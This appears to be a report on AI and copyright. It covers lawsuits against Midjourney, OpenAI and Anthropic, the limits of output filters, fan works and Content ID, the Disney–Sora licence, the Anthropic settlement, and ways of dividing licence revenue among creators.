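Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. They accuse it of producing pictures of characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader. Midjourney says its training was fair use. Sizov reports in *Midjourney* (2026) that the studios' lead lawyer says they want to stop the company from copying their films and shows, not shut it down.

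Midjourney has demanded records of how the studios use AI. It hopes to show that they also train models on unlicensed works, which would support its claim that such training is normal in the industry. A magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some records but rejected the broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*.

On September 29, 2026, the court approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of its training images and videos, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). This should help the studios show which of their pictures Midjourney copied. The court has not yet decided whether the outputs infringe.

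### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, with some errors, in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that both the model's memorised lyrics and the chatbot's answers were infringing copies.

OpenAI argued that the EU's text-and-data-mining exception covered the copying. The court disagreed because a model that stores lyrics does more than analyse them, and storing them interferes with the songwriters' ability to earn money from their work. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the answers because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models. OpenAI's appeal was pending in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues.

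If higher courts agree, memorisation could give European authors a claim even when the training itself falls under the exception. But this would help only authors whose works a model has memorised.

### The 499 songs

Universal and other music publishers accuse Anthropic of copying the lyrics to 499 songs to train Claude and of reproducing them for users. Both sides have asked Judge Eumi Lee in California to decide the main issues without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers say Claude produced the original lyrics, distorted versions and AI-written substitutes on request, which sets their case apart from authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta. They also argue that AI lyrics flood streaming services and dilute the market for human songs.

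Anthropic replies that the lyrics came with huge amounts of web text and that training on them was transformative. It also disputes the market harm. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026) reports that Anthropic quotes Universal telling investors in March 2026 that there was "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". That statement is awkward for Universal, although the fourth fair use factor also covers harm that would follow if the use became widespread.

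Anthropic also argues that it does not need the publishers' lyrics. In PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026), the publishers cite *Warhol* to argue that a company with no particular need for the lyrics has no justification for copying them. This argument is strongest for outputs that people use as lyrics and weaker for training, because a developer may need a lot of varied text without needing any particular song.

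At a hearing on October 21, 2026, Judge Lee seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence and said that AI "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that she was less sympathetic at a later hearing, where she called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output. She had not ruled by then.

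A mash-up that borrows only a few ordinary words from each song may not infringe, in which case it wouldn't need a fair use defence. One that borrows memorable lines is harder to defend as fair use under *Warhol* if it serves as the lyrics of another song, though a joke about the originals would have a better claim.

The maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement are $150,000 a work, or about $75 million for 499 songs. The publishers also sued over more than 20,000 songs, for which the maximum would be at least $3 billion. A judge dismissed those claims in November but let the publishers amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

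### Who answers for the output

In the United States, the direct infringer is usually the person whose deliberate act causes the copy. Anthropic says that person is the user who asks Claude for lyrics, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the examples in the case. The publishers reply that Anthropic's filters show it controls what Claude produces.

Cooper and colleagues suggest assigning responsibility according to how hard the user had to work to get the copy. The provider has the greater responsibility if a simple request produces a whole song, but a user who makes thousands of attempts to defeat the safeguards should bear more of it. This rule is sensible for text but less clear for characters. A user who asks Midjourney for Darth Vader by name intends to get him, yet Midjourney has built and sold the tool that draws him.

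An AI provider can also be liable for helping someone else infringe. The publishers dropped such claims in the 499-song case, so they must now show that Anthropic itself made the infringing outputs. Midjourney has asked the court to reject the studios' similar claim, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited the liability of internet service providers. The studios answer that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Midjourney's motion was still pending in October.

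If courts held only users responsible, copyright owners would have to pursue many people who each made a few pictures. The owners would probably sue only those who sold their pictures.

### What filters can and cannot block

Some filters compare an answer with protected works before the user sees it. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini often returned only a notice naming the book it had been about to reproduce. They infer that Google keeps copies of these books to check answers against. Those copies might themselves need a licence or an exception.

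Training a model to refuse does not remove the text it has memorised. In tests on Llama 3.1 405B, this training greatly reduced copying from several books, but fine-tuning brought much of the copying back. Filters also do little to stop copying by open models, because people can run those models on their own computers without the filter.

Exact text is the easiest to block. It is harder to determine automatically whether a new story takes too much of an existing plot, or whether a picture of Batman is a parody. A stricter filter lets fewer infringing adaptations through but blocks more lawful quotations and jokes.

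Filters can still help a developer in court. The Copyright Office said in 2025 that effective safeguards make the third fair use factor, the amount copied, count less against training. Filters would help less if a court treated the model itself as an infringing copy, as the Munich court did. Liu and colleagues argue that evidence of memorisation could also have changed the London case against Stability AI, which depended on whether the model contained copies.

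### How much this helps creators

No one has measured what share of AI output infringes copyright, but for most novelists it is probably small. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, even when researchers prompted it with the exact preceding words. People who use AI to write romances rarely prompt it that way.

Suppose AI-made books cost the novelist in the earlier example $2,000 a year, and one in 20 copies enough of her work to infringe. If each book took the same amount in sales from her, she would recover about $100 a year by getting every infringing one removed. A stock photographer who loses a sale to an AI picture of a tennis ball would usually recover nothing.

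Studios have more to gain, because users often want their characters specifically. Owners of famous songs and books also benefit more than beginners, since models are more likely to memorise popular works. Even for *Harry Potter*, lost book sales may be a minor problem, because extracting nearly all of the book from Claude cost far more than buying a copy, and the cheaper copy extracted from Gemini left out almost a quarter of the text.

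Copied output could matter more to other authors if it led courts to rule that training was not fair use, because developers would then have to pay for books their models never repeat. But the argument against fair use weakens as developers get better at preventing copies, and their models can still produce lawful imitations that compete with those authors.

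## Fan-made works and AI tools for making them

Many people who put Darth Vader or Harry Potter into new stories, drawings, videos and songs are fans who expect no payment. Some of these works are fair use, but many are derivative works that need the copyright owner's permission, which few fans have. Owners mostly tolerate them, a practice that developed when a good fan work took a lot of time to make and nobody earned much from it. With AI, a fan can make one in minutes, and the company that supplies the tool may charge for its use.

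### The customs of fan fiction

The fan fiction site FanFiction.Net has 12 million users and the non-profit Archive of Our Own (AO3) has more than 8.2 million, according to MTLR's *DMCA vs. Fair Use*. Fans who post there usually credit the original author, don't sell their stories, and take a story down if the owner objects. These informal rules don't make an infringing story lawful, and an owner who has ignored fan fiction for years can still sue over a new piece. But they keep fans from competing with owners for sales, and few owners want to sue their most enthusiastic customers.

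Some authors have objected anyway. Anne Rice asked fans not to write about her vampires, and FanFiction.Net removed the stories. J.K. Rowling has generally accepted unpaid fan fiction and once praised a free online encyclopedia of her books. But when a publisher planned to sell a printed version, she and Warner Bros. sued and won, largely because the book copied too much of her wording.

AO3 belongs to the Organization for Transformative Works, a charity that fans set up in 2007. The charity argues that transformative, non-commercial fan works are fair use. This argument is good for a story that retells a novel from a neglected character's viewpoint, but it is weaker for a long sequel that gives readers more of the same, because the Supreme Court held in *Warhol* that a new meaning is not enough by itself to make a use fair. Courts have rarely ruled on unpaid fan fiction, so the legal status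 of much of it remains uncertain.

### *Axanar* and *Fifty Shades*

In 2015 Paramount and CBS, which had tolerated amateur *Star Trek* films for decades, sued the makers of *Axanar*. Its producer, Alec Peters, had raised more than $1 million from fans for a feature-length prequel with professional actors and crew. In January 2017 a judge rejected the fair use defence, and the two sides settled before a jury could decide whether the film was too similar to *Star Trek*. The settlement allowed Peters to make two 15-minute segments.

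During the case, the studios published guidelines for other fan filmmakers. A fan film could last 15 minutes, or 30 in two parts, and its makers could raise up to $50,000 but could not pay anyone to work on it. These limits gave fans some certainty and made it hard for a fan film to look like an official one.

E.L. James first posted the story that became *Fifty Shades of Grey* as free fan fiction about the couple in Stephenie Meyer's *Twilight*. To sell it, she renamed the couple, and because her version had no vampires, little of Meyer's expression remained. The trilogy sold more than 100 million copies. Meyer did not sue and earned nothing from those sales. Some fans resented being asked to buy a story their comments had helped improve.

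Changing the names, setting and recognisable plot details of a fan novel used to take weeks of careful work. An AI model can now do it much faster, so more fan works could end up on sale without a licence.

### Whether reuse helps or harms the original

A fan work may take sales from the original or advertise it. The best evidence comes from music, because researchers can count sales before and after other people reuse a song.

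In April 2009 YouTube blocked nearly all music videos in Germany during a royalty dispute with GEMA, the German collecting society. Kretschmer and Peukert (2020), in *Video Killed the Radio Star?*, compared sales of the 1,000 highest-grossing songs, with and without YouTube videos, in the four weeks before and after the block. By their most conservative estimate, losing the videos reduced a song's sales by about 6%. The effect was about the same for songs whose videos came largely from users, so fans' videos seem to have promoted the music as effectively as official ones did.

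YouTube and GEMA settled in October 2016, and hundreds of thousands of songs became available in users' videos almost immediately. *The Interplay of User-Generated Content, Content Industry Revenues, and Platform Regulation* (Wlömert, Papies and colleagues, 2024) compared 378,460 of these songs with 236,102 songs that stayed unavailable. On average, a song's streams on other services rose by about 6%. Older and less popular songs gained streams, but hits and new releases lost them. The table gives the estimated effect on yearly revenue outside YouTube for the songs in the study.

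| Source of revenue | Without users' videos | With users' videos | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid streaming | €101.8 million | €86.5 million | −15% |
| Free streaming with advertisements | €5.0 million | €4.3 million | −15% |
| Downloads | €73.6 million | €69.0 million | −6% |
| Total | €180.4 million | €159.7 million | −11% |

The average song can gain streams while the industry as a whole loses them, because a few hits account for most listening. Suppose 99 obscure songs with 100 streams each gain 6%, and one hit with 100,000 streams loses 15%. The average gain per song is nearly 6%, but total streams fall by 13%.

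YouTube's payments were too small to make up the difference. In 2019 it paid about €0.0002 for each play of a user's video, compared with €0.006 for a paid stream elsewhere. At YouTube's rate, covering the lost €20.7 million would have taken about 103 billion plays, nearly five times the songs' total streams on the other services. The 11% loss is a projection from a statistical model and depends heavily on how well the model describes a small number of hits.

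The two German studies may differ because people's habits had changed. In 2009 a video could persuade someone to buy a song. By 2016 many people paid for streaming, and a play on YouTube could directly replace a play on Spotify. The losses among new releases are also more worrying for creators' incentives, because most works earn most of their money early.

Sampling, in which a musician puts part of an old recording into a new song, seems to help the original artist a little. *What is the Value of Re-use?* (Watson, 2017) looked at samples and cover versions and found that reuse raised the original artist's streams by 3% on average. The increase was 6% for little-known artists and zero for stars.

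In *Sampling Increases Music Sales* (2018), Schuster, Mitchell and Brown estimated that being sampled in a hit earned the original song about $1,264 in extra sales over 20 weeks. They argue that some sampling should therefore be presumed to be fair use. But an owner who can charge the maker of a hit for a licence might easily lose more than $1,264 in fees if sampling became free. A sample in a song few people hear would also add much less to the original's sales.

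### The TikTok dispute

Universal Music Group withdrew its songs from TikTok from February to May 2024. TikTok had been paying when a user put a song in a video, but not when other people watched the video. Universal thought this was too little, while TikTok said it was promoting the music.

Researchers have used the withdrawal to test these claims, but they disagree about whether it raised or lowered streams on other services. *The Impact of Social Media on Music Demand* (2024) found that streams of the removed songs rose by 2–3% on other services, which suggests that TikTok had been taking listeners from them. Bairathi, in *Social media music consumption and cross platform spillover effects*, found that Spotify streams of Universal's songs fell by 2.2%. *The Value of Silence* found no significant effect overall. It found that songs that had been on TikTok, mostly by well-known artists,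 gained 2–3%, while Universal's other songs, mostly by lesser-known artists, lost 1–3%, probably because fewer people were discovering those artists.

The disagreement is partly about how to measure the effect. Papies points out in *The Impact of Social Media on Music Demand*, a later abstract, that 10% of songs account for 95% of the videos people make with music on TikTok. Measuring the typical song's percentage change can therefore give a different answer from measuring total streams. *The Value of Silence* tried several methods and still found no loss for the songs that had been on TikTok.

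The same study estimates that leaving TikTok permanently would earn Universal an extra $317 million a year from Spotify, compared with the roughly $111 million a year that TikTok was paying. The $317 million looks much too high. Spotify paid about $10 billion to all music rights holders in 2024, so a 3% increase in that total would be only $300 million, and Universal receives only part of the total.

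Video clips may work more like advertisements. *Pirating Foes or Creative Friends?* examined unlicensed clips that condense television series. When a takedown campaign removed such clips from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, views of the original series fell by about 3%, according to TorrentFreak's *‘Pirated’ TikTok Clips Help to Promote TV Series, Research Finds*.

None of these studies covers fan fiction or AI-made works. Most readers of fan fiction already know the original, so fan fiction will bring it few new readers, though it may keep existing ones interested until the next book. The music studies suggest that beginners have more to gain than stars when other people reuse their work, but fans mostly write about characters who are already famous.

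### How Content ID made reuse pay

YouTube's Content ID system lets owners earn money from videos they never licensed. An owner supplies a reference copy of a song or film, and software turns it into a digital fingerprint and checks every new upload for a match. When it finds one, it blocks the video, leaves it up and reports how many people watch it, or runs advertisements and sends the owner the revenue, depending on what the owner chose in advance. *Computational Copyright* (2023) notes that tracing the ownership of so many uploads by hand would be very difficult.

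Copyright owners chose to monetise over 90% of the more than one billion Content ID claims made in the second half of 2023, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* puts total payments since the system began at more than $12 billion. YouTube said in *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* that users' videos generated over 30% of the $4 billion it had recently paid for music.

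*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025) describes this as a move from taking videos down to licensing them automatically. Automatic licensing avoids the cost of negotiating over each video, which would usually exceed what the video earns. Cumulative payments rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2022 to $12 billion two years later, an average of $1.5 billion a year. With 2.2 billion claims in 2024, that is roughly 70 cents a claim. This figure is rough because old claims keep earning, but it explains why the system is worth far more to a record company with a huge catalogue than to one songwriter.

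Only about 7,700 partners, such as studios, labels and collecting societies, had direct access to Content ID in late 2023. Smaller musicians generally have to go through a distributor that takes a share. The software cannot determine whether a matching clip is fair use. Users disputed fewer than 1% of claims, but over 65% of the disputes ended in their favour, usually because the owner dropped the claim or did not respond. Some users with a good case probably never dispute a claim.

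Content ID depends on finding a piece of the original in the copy. An AI-made video of Elsa from *Frozen* may contain no frame or sound from the film, so Content ID's fingerprint would have nothing to match. An AI company could instead count requests for Elsa before it makes the videos, but it would need a way to recognise requests that describe her without naming her.

### What AI changes

The time and skill needed to make fan works limited their number. Someone who writes 1,000 words an hour needs 100 hours to draft a 100,000-word novel. In the 50-author experiment, fine-tuning a model and generating that much raw text cost $81. Most AI-made fan stories will have few readers, as most AI-made books do, but a fan can now get a particular story on request and may feel less need to wait for the official sequel.

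The promotional benefit of fan works is also limited, because each person can discover *Star Trek* only once. But viewers can choose a fan-made episode over an official one every evening, as long as they have free time. An owner who gained from the first thousand fan films may therefore lose from the next hundred thousand.

Quality used to separate fan films from official ones. *Axanar* needed a million dollars, actors and a crew to look professional. The *Star Trek* guidelines restrict money and paid labour, which was a sensible way to limit quality in 2016. If not this year, then probably soon, a fan with $200 and an AI video tool could make 15 minutes of film that many viewers would accept as official, without paying anyone to work on it. Only the guideline on length would still have much effect.

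The most important change is that AI companies now earn money from unpaid fan works. A fan may follow every custom and give the video away, but the AI company still charges the fan a subscription or a fee for making it. US courts have faced a similar problem with photocopying. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled against a commercial copy shop that sold students packs of readings, and it refused to let the shop rely on the students' non-commercial purpose. An AI company can reply that it sells a general tool, like a pencil or a camera, but that comparison is weak when its model has learned to draw Elsa from pictures of her and does most of the drawing.

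AI users also compete with human fan artists, such as the Pixiv illustrators who began uploading less. These artists borrowed the characters themselves, so they have little basis for objecting when others use them too, but they often find paying clients through their drawings.

### Sora and the Disney licence

In September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator, with a social app where users could put themselves into short AI-made videos and share them. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

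At first, OpenAI let users generate copyrighted characters unless the copyright owner had opted out, and videos of well-known cartoon characters spread within hours. Studios protested, and a few days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more control and said the company would try to share revenue with those who wanted users to generate their characters. OpenAI also restricted videos of real people such as Martin Luther King Jr., but only after complaints from families and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

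In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters to OpenAI for use in Sora, while it was already suing Midjourney over pictures of its characters. The licence was to last three years, and Disney+ would show a selection of users' videos, according to Laughing Place's *OpenAI to Shut Down Sora App, Bringing Disney Deal to an End*. Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that Disney was to receive stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) and no cash fee.

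Content ID pays owners more when videos containing their work get more views. Warrants would have paid Disney according to OpenAI's share price, regardless of how often users requested Mickey Mouse. That arrangement may have suited two large companies that expected to gain from each other, but it would not give a novelist income to pay her rent.

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora. Downloads had fallen by 45% by January, and the company wanted the computing power for other products. The Decoder's *Disney pulls out of OpenAI partnership* reports that an internal memo ruled out moving Sora into ChatGPT for the same reason. OpenAI's deal with Disney also ended, and Axios reports that no money had changed hands. Disney said it would keep looking for ways to work with AI platforms.

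The best-known attempt to license fan-made AI videos ended without showing what fans would pay or what an owner would earn. Its failure is weak evidence against such licences, because OpenAI closed the whole product. The closure does suggest that AI video was expensive to supply at the time, which would leave less revenue to share.

### The stories that trained the models

Fan writers object that AI developers collected stories they had given away to other fans. In 2023 users noticed that Sudowrite, an AI writing tool, could produce detailed text about the Omegaverse, a type of erotic story that fans had developed with its own peculiar vocabulary. Gizmodo reported that Sudowrite had used billions of words from AO3, but the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, so Sudowrite's developers may not have collected the stories themselves. Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* describes Common Crawl, a huge public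 copy of the web that many developers use, as a likely way the stories were collected.

AO3's stories were in Common Crawl. The Organization for Transformative Works, a charity, said in a May 2023 statement, *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, that it had asked Common Crawl in December 2022 to stop copying the site. It could not remove stories from existing datasets. It advised writers to restrict their stories to registered users, which offers some protection but reduces the number of readers.

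In April 2025 someone using the name nyuuzyou copied 12.6 million AO3 stories and put them on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, according to The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time*. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* lists seven fan sites whose contents the same person had copied. The sites demanded removal under US copyright law, and nyuuzyou formally contested the demands.

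Fan writers can get a dataset of their work taken down more easily than they can get paid for its use. US law denies copyright to any part of a work that uses someone else's material unlawfully. A fan story that is fair use belongs to its author, apart from the borrowed elements, but one that infringes may have little or no protection. A fan who sues an AI developer may therefore first have to prove that she was entitled to write the story. She must also have registered it, which few fans do, and she would struggle to show lost sales of something she gave away. AO3 cannot sell a licence for her because writers keep whatever rights they have.

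The same statement allowed AI-made stories on AO3 on the grounds that the site exists to preserve all fan works. This angered many fans. Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?* reports that some threatened to remove their own stories. Commenters argued that a machine cannot be a fan. Others replied that nobody could reliably detect AI text, so a ban would lead people to hide it and expose human writers to false accusations.

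Commenters also disliked the charity's view that writers should be able to opt out of training, and wanted developers to ask first. This is awkward for fan writers, because few of them asked permission before borrowing their characters. But they can fairly say that they took no money and did not try to replace the original author, while a developer that sells a story-writing tool can't claim either with much confidence.

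### Tolerance, licences, a legal right or enforcement

Owners could keep tolerating fan works. This costs nothing and has served fans well, but it depends on owners' goodwill, which they may withdraw if AI-made versions start to take sales. They would probably struggle to write rules that stop the AI versions but allow other fan works. Owners can also tolerate fans and still sue AI companies, which are much easier to find and have more money.

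Platform licences would bring owners some income, as Content ID does, but they can restrict what fans publish. Amazon's Kindle Worlds, which ran from 2013 to 2018, sold fan fiction about licensed television series and books. It paid writers up to 35% of net revenue and also paid the owners, but it banned pornography and stories that mixed characters from different series, both of which fans often write. Licences can also weaken fans' legal position, because some courts treat an unlicensed use as less fair when a licence was available. This is partly why the Organization for Transformative Works opposes licensing fan works.

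Since 2012, Canadian copyright law has given individuals a legal right to use published works to make new ones for non-commercial purposes. They must credit the source where reasonable and have grounds to believe that the copy they used was lawful. The new work must not substantially harm the market for the original. The exception also lets a website distribute the new work. The Organization for Transformative Works thinks most fan works would meet such conditions, and it has told the US government that a safe harbour was worth considering.

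A rule like Canada's exception for non-commercial user-generated content would protect the writer of an ordinary fan story better than US fair use does, because she could check the conditions before posting. AI makes it harder to apply the last condition, that the new work not substantially harm the market for the original. One AI-made *Star Trek* episode will not measurably harm that market, but a million of them might, and the rule applies to each person's work separately. Legislators also wrote the rule for people who make works themselves, and it does not clearly cover a company that makes them for paying customers.

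Stricter enforcement would be the worst choice for most fans and for many lesser-known creators. Peukert reviews studies of anti-piracy laws in France and Sweden, which found that the laws raised sales but that the effect was typically gone within six months. Automatic blocking would also remove parodies and other lawful works. If fan works are at all like YouTube videos, blocking them would protect hits but hurt works that need the publicity.

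The most sensible combination would give individuals a clear right to share non-commercial fan works, however they make them, and require companies that sell AI tools for generating characters to get a licence from the copyright owner. This would keep the custom that fans do not sell their work and make the companies that profit pay. Owners who dislike AI versions could refuse a licence, as Rice refused fan fiction. The arrangement would not cover a fan who runs an open model on her own computer, because there would be no company for the owner to charge.

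## Licences and settlements, and how the money is divided

AI companies have paid for creative work mainly by settling lawsuits over copies they had already made and by buying licences. The largest known payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers. It pays about $3,000 a book, of which a novelist with a publisher gets half, and it covers only a fraction of what Anthropic downloaded.

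### What Anthropic paid for

Judge Alsup ruled in 2025 that Anthropic's training was fair use, which left only the piracy claims for trial. Anthropic settled those claims, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on July 20, 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

A book qualified if Anthropic had downloaded it from either of two pirate libraries and it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent. It also had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These conditions allowed every owner in the case to seek statutory damages, which don't require proof of lost sales. The final list had 482,460 works. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files, but some were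 duplicates and many were books that hadn't been registered in time.

Statutory damages normally start at $750 a work and can reach $150,000. For the whole list, Anthropic would have owed $362 million at the minimum and $72 billion at the maximum. The court pointed out that $3,000 a work was four times the minimum, while objectors compared it with the maximum. The judge answered that the authors might have lost at trial, and that a verdict of many billions could have exceeded constitutional limits on damages.

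The $3,000 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement reflects statutory damages and the risks of a trial. Nobody calculated what a book was worth as training data for Claude, although Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, calls the sum the first court-recognised value for AI training data. Anthropic told the court that none of the models it had released commercially was trained on any part of the two pirate collections. It must destroy the pirated files but can keep its models.

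The owners of the listed books gave up their claims over Anthropic's past training on them, because the settlement covers all copying up to August 25, 2025. They kept any claims over Claude's outputs and later conduct, as the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains. The owners of 1,802 works opted out, and about 100 of those authors and publishers have since filed their own lawsuits.

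### From $1.5 billion to one author's payment

The authors' lawyers first asked for 20% of the fund, or $300 million, and later for 12.5%. Judge Martínez-Olguín thought even 12.5% would be a windfall. At their normal rates, the lawyers valued their actual and expected work at $27.1 million. She awarded 3.75 times that, or $101.6 million, which is 6.8% of the fund. Cutting the fee from 12.5% to 6.8% left about $190 more for each claimed book.

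Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) gives the first instalment as $2,203.56 for each of 449,731 claimed works. Owners began receiving it in the week of November 23, 2026. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing that month made the last $450 million due within 30 days. After legal fees, this final payment should add about $930 a book, for a total of roughly $3,140.

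Authors and publishers split the money equally by default, so a novelist whose publisher still holds the rights gets about $1,570. For educational books, the contract sets the split. Self-published authors and authors who have regained their rights keep the full amount. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) traces the equal split to a common contract clause on the proceeds of infringement suits. Many authors resent the split because they wrote the books, though half is much more than their usual royalty of 10–15% on a hardcover. The publisher Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list, which would bring it about $21 million.

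### What licences have cost

The best-known prices come from news reports and company statements, and several of the largest deals date from 2024.

| Seller and buyer | Year | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI | 2024 | Over $250 million in five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services |
| Informa, owner of Taylor & Francis, to Microsoft and others | 2024 | Over $75 million in the year |
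| HarperCollins to Microsoft | 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years |
| *New York Times* to Amazon | 2025 | $20–25 million a year |
| Universal Music to Udio | 2025 | Undisclosed |
| Warner Music to Udio and Suno | 2025 | Undisclosed |

Staff journalists usually have no legal claim to a share of the income from AI licences, because their employer owns the copyright. *Le Monde*, unusually for a newspaper, has agreed to give its journalists a quarter of what it earns from these licences.

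HarperCollins asked authors for permission and offered them half of the $5,000. According to AI Law Wiki, one objector to the Anthropic settlement complained that it let an AI company settle mass piracy for less than the price of licences. The HarperCollins price somewhat supports this complaint, but it comes from only one deal, for books the publisher selected. A developer that wanted half a million books would probably expect a discount. The settlement also gave Anthropic no right to use the books in future.

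Universal and Warner sued Udio and Suno, whose software generates songs from written requests, and later agreed to license music to them. Under the deals, Udio stopped users from downloading the songs they generate, and Suno agreed to limit downloads to paying customers. These restrictions may be worth more to musicians than the licence fees, because keeping AI songs off Spotify protects the royalties that human musicians share there. Suno can afford substantial fees, since it recently reported $300 million in annual recurring revenue (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *What's a Credit Worth?*). The companies did not announce what any individual musician would receive.

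Shutterstock, which sells stock pictures, also licenses them to AI developers and runs its own image generator. Its Contributor Fund gives photographers and illustrators a share of the income, based largely on how many of their pictures are in the training data. Some contributors have reported getting less than a cent per picture. At one cent, someone with 2,000 pictures would receive $20, the same as they would earn from 200 ordinary downloads at Shutterstock's minimum royalty of ten cents.

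### How much this adds to an author's income

The Authors Guild found that the median full-time author earned $10,000 from books in 2022. The one-time payment of $1,570 from Anthropic is about 16% of that, and equals the author's royalties on about 630 hardcovers at $2.50 each. HarperCollins's $2,500 comes to $833 a year over the three-year licence, or about 8% of the median income. An author with ten qualifying books would receive much more, but many of the lowest earners have only one or two.

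*Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors considered the payment small compared with the continuing threat from AI. In the earlier example, imitations that took a fifth of a novel's income cost its author and publisher about $13,000 in present value. The whole $3,140 would cover less than a quarter of that, so they would need similar payments from about four AI companies to recover the loss. But Anthropic paid for piracy, which other developers may be able to avoid by buying one copy of each book.

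### Four ways to divide a pool

When a developer pays one sum for a large collection, someone has to decide how to divide the money. The Anthropic settlement pays the same amount for every book, whether it sold a million copies or 100. This equal split is cheap to administer and hard to manipulate, because registrations fixed the list of books in advance, but it doesn't account for how useful each book was.

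A pool can instead pay by volume, as the Contributor Fund largely does. This rewards people who upload many pictures, which AI now makes easy, so the pool needs strict rules about which pictures count. Streaming services and Content ID pay by use, but they need a recognisable recording, which a generated song may not contain. An AI company could count requests that name an artist, but most requests probably don't name one.

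The fourth way is to pay for measured influence on the model's output. Researchers often start from the Shapley value, a game theory rule that gives each participant the average value they add across every order in which the participants could join.

Suppose an image generator would earn $600 a month if it trained only on Ana's photographs, $300 if it trained only on Ben's, $700 if it trained on both, and nothing if it trained on neither. Ana adds $600 if she joins first and $400 if she joins after Ben, so her share is the average, $500. Ben adds $300 if he joins first and $100 if he joins after Ana, so his share is $200. The two shares add up to the full $700. Paying each of them only what the generator would lose if they left would give Ana $400 and Ben $100. That would leave $200 over, because each set of photographs can partly replace the other.

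Suppose also that Ana supplied 900 pictures and Ben 100, and that 60% of the requests that mentioned either of them mentioned Ana. The four rules would divide the $700 as follows.

| Rule | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $350 | $350 |
| By volume | $630 | $70 |
| By use | $420 | $280 |
| Shapley value | $500 | $200 |

An important weakness of the Shapley value for AI is that it measures how useful a contribution is, but not who developed the style. If Ana were the only contributor, she would get all $600 the generator earns. If someone then added lawful imitations of her photographs that were equally useful for training, the generator would still earn $600, but the imitator would get half.

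It is also impractical to calculate exactly, because it requires a value for every possible combination of creators. Two photographers have four combinations, including the one with neither. Twenty-two musicians have about 4.2 million, and each could require training a separate model. Researchers therefore use faster methods that estimate each creator's influence from an existing model.

### How accurate the estimates are

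Zhang and colleagues ask how a music company should pay when these estimates contain errors. In their framework, each musician gets

payment = fixed fee + ρ × (measured influence × revenue)

where ρ is the royalty rate. The best rate is I/α, kept between 0 and 1. I shows how well measured influence tracks true influence. It is normally 0 if the measurement is useless and 1 if it is perfect. The number α shows how strongly the musician dislikes unpredictable income. With α at 2, an I of 0.8 gives a royalty rate of 40%, and an I of 0.05 gives 2.5%, so nearly all of the payment would be a fixed fee.

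This formula assumes that someone, such as a regulator, wants payments to follow contributions. A company that cares only about profit would choose a fixed fee even if contributions could be measured fairly well, because musicians would want extra money to accept the risk of a royalty.

To test the measurements, the researchers fine-tuned an audio model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained 22 more versions that each left out one artist. They used the differences between the versions to estimate each artist's true influence on 200 generated pieces. Two faster methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about a thousand. One method's scores ran in the wrong direction for six of the 22 artists, and the other's did for three. At most one artist's influence could be measured well enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee.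 A second test, with 100 artists and a model that writes melodies and harmonies, found no such artist.

The test leaves out one artist at a time, so it understates the influence of artists who resemble each other, as it did for Ana and Ben. It also measures an artist's effect on the model's predictions, which may differ from the effect on sales. Both problems make accurate royalties harder to calculate, so the case for fixed fees remains strong for now. Halving the loss from inaccurate measurement would require estimates with a signal-to-noise ratio 25 to 40 times as high.

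In September 2025, Stim, which collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, launched an AI licence that relies on software to trace outputs back to songs. Musicians should want independent tests of any such software before much of their income depends on it.

Paying every artist the same fixed fee can also cause problems. In the framework, artists with the best alternatives leave first, and they tend to have distinctive styles that other artists' work cannot replace.

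### When payment ends a creator's sales

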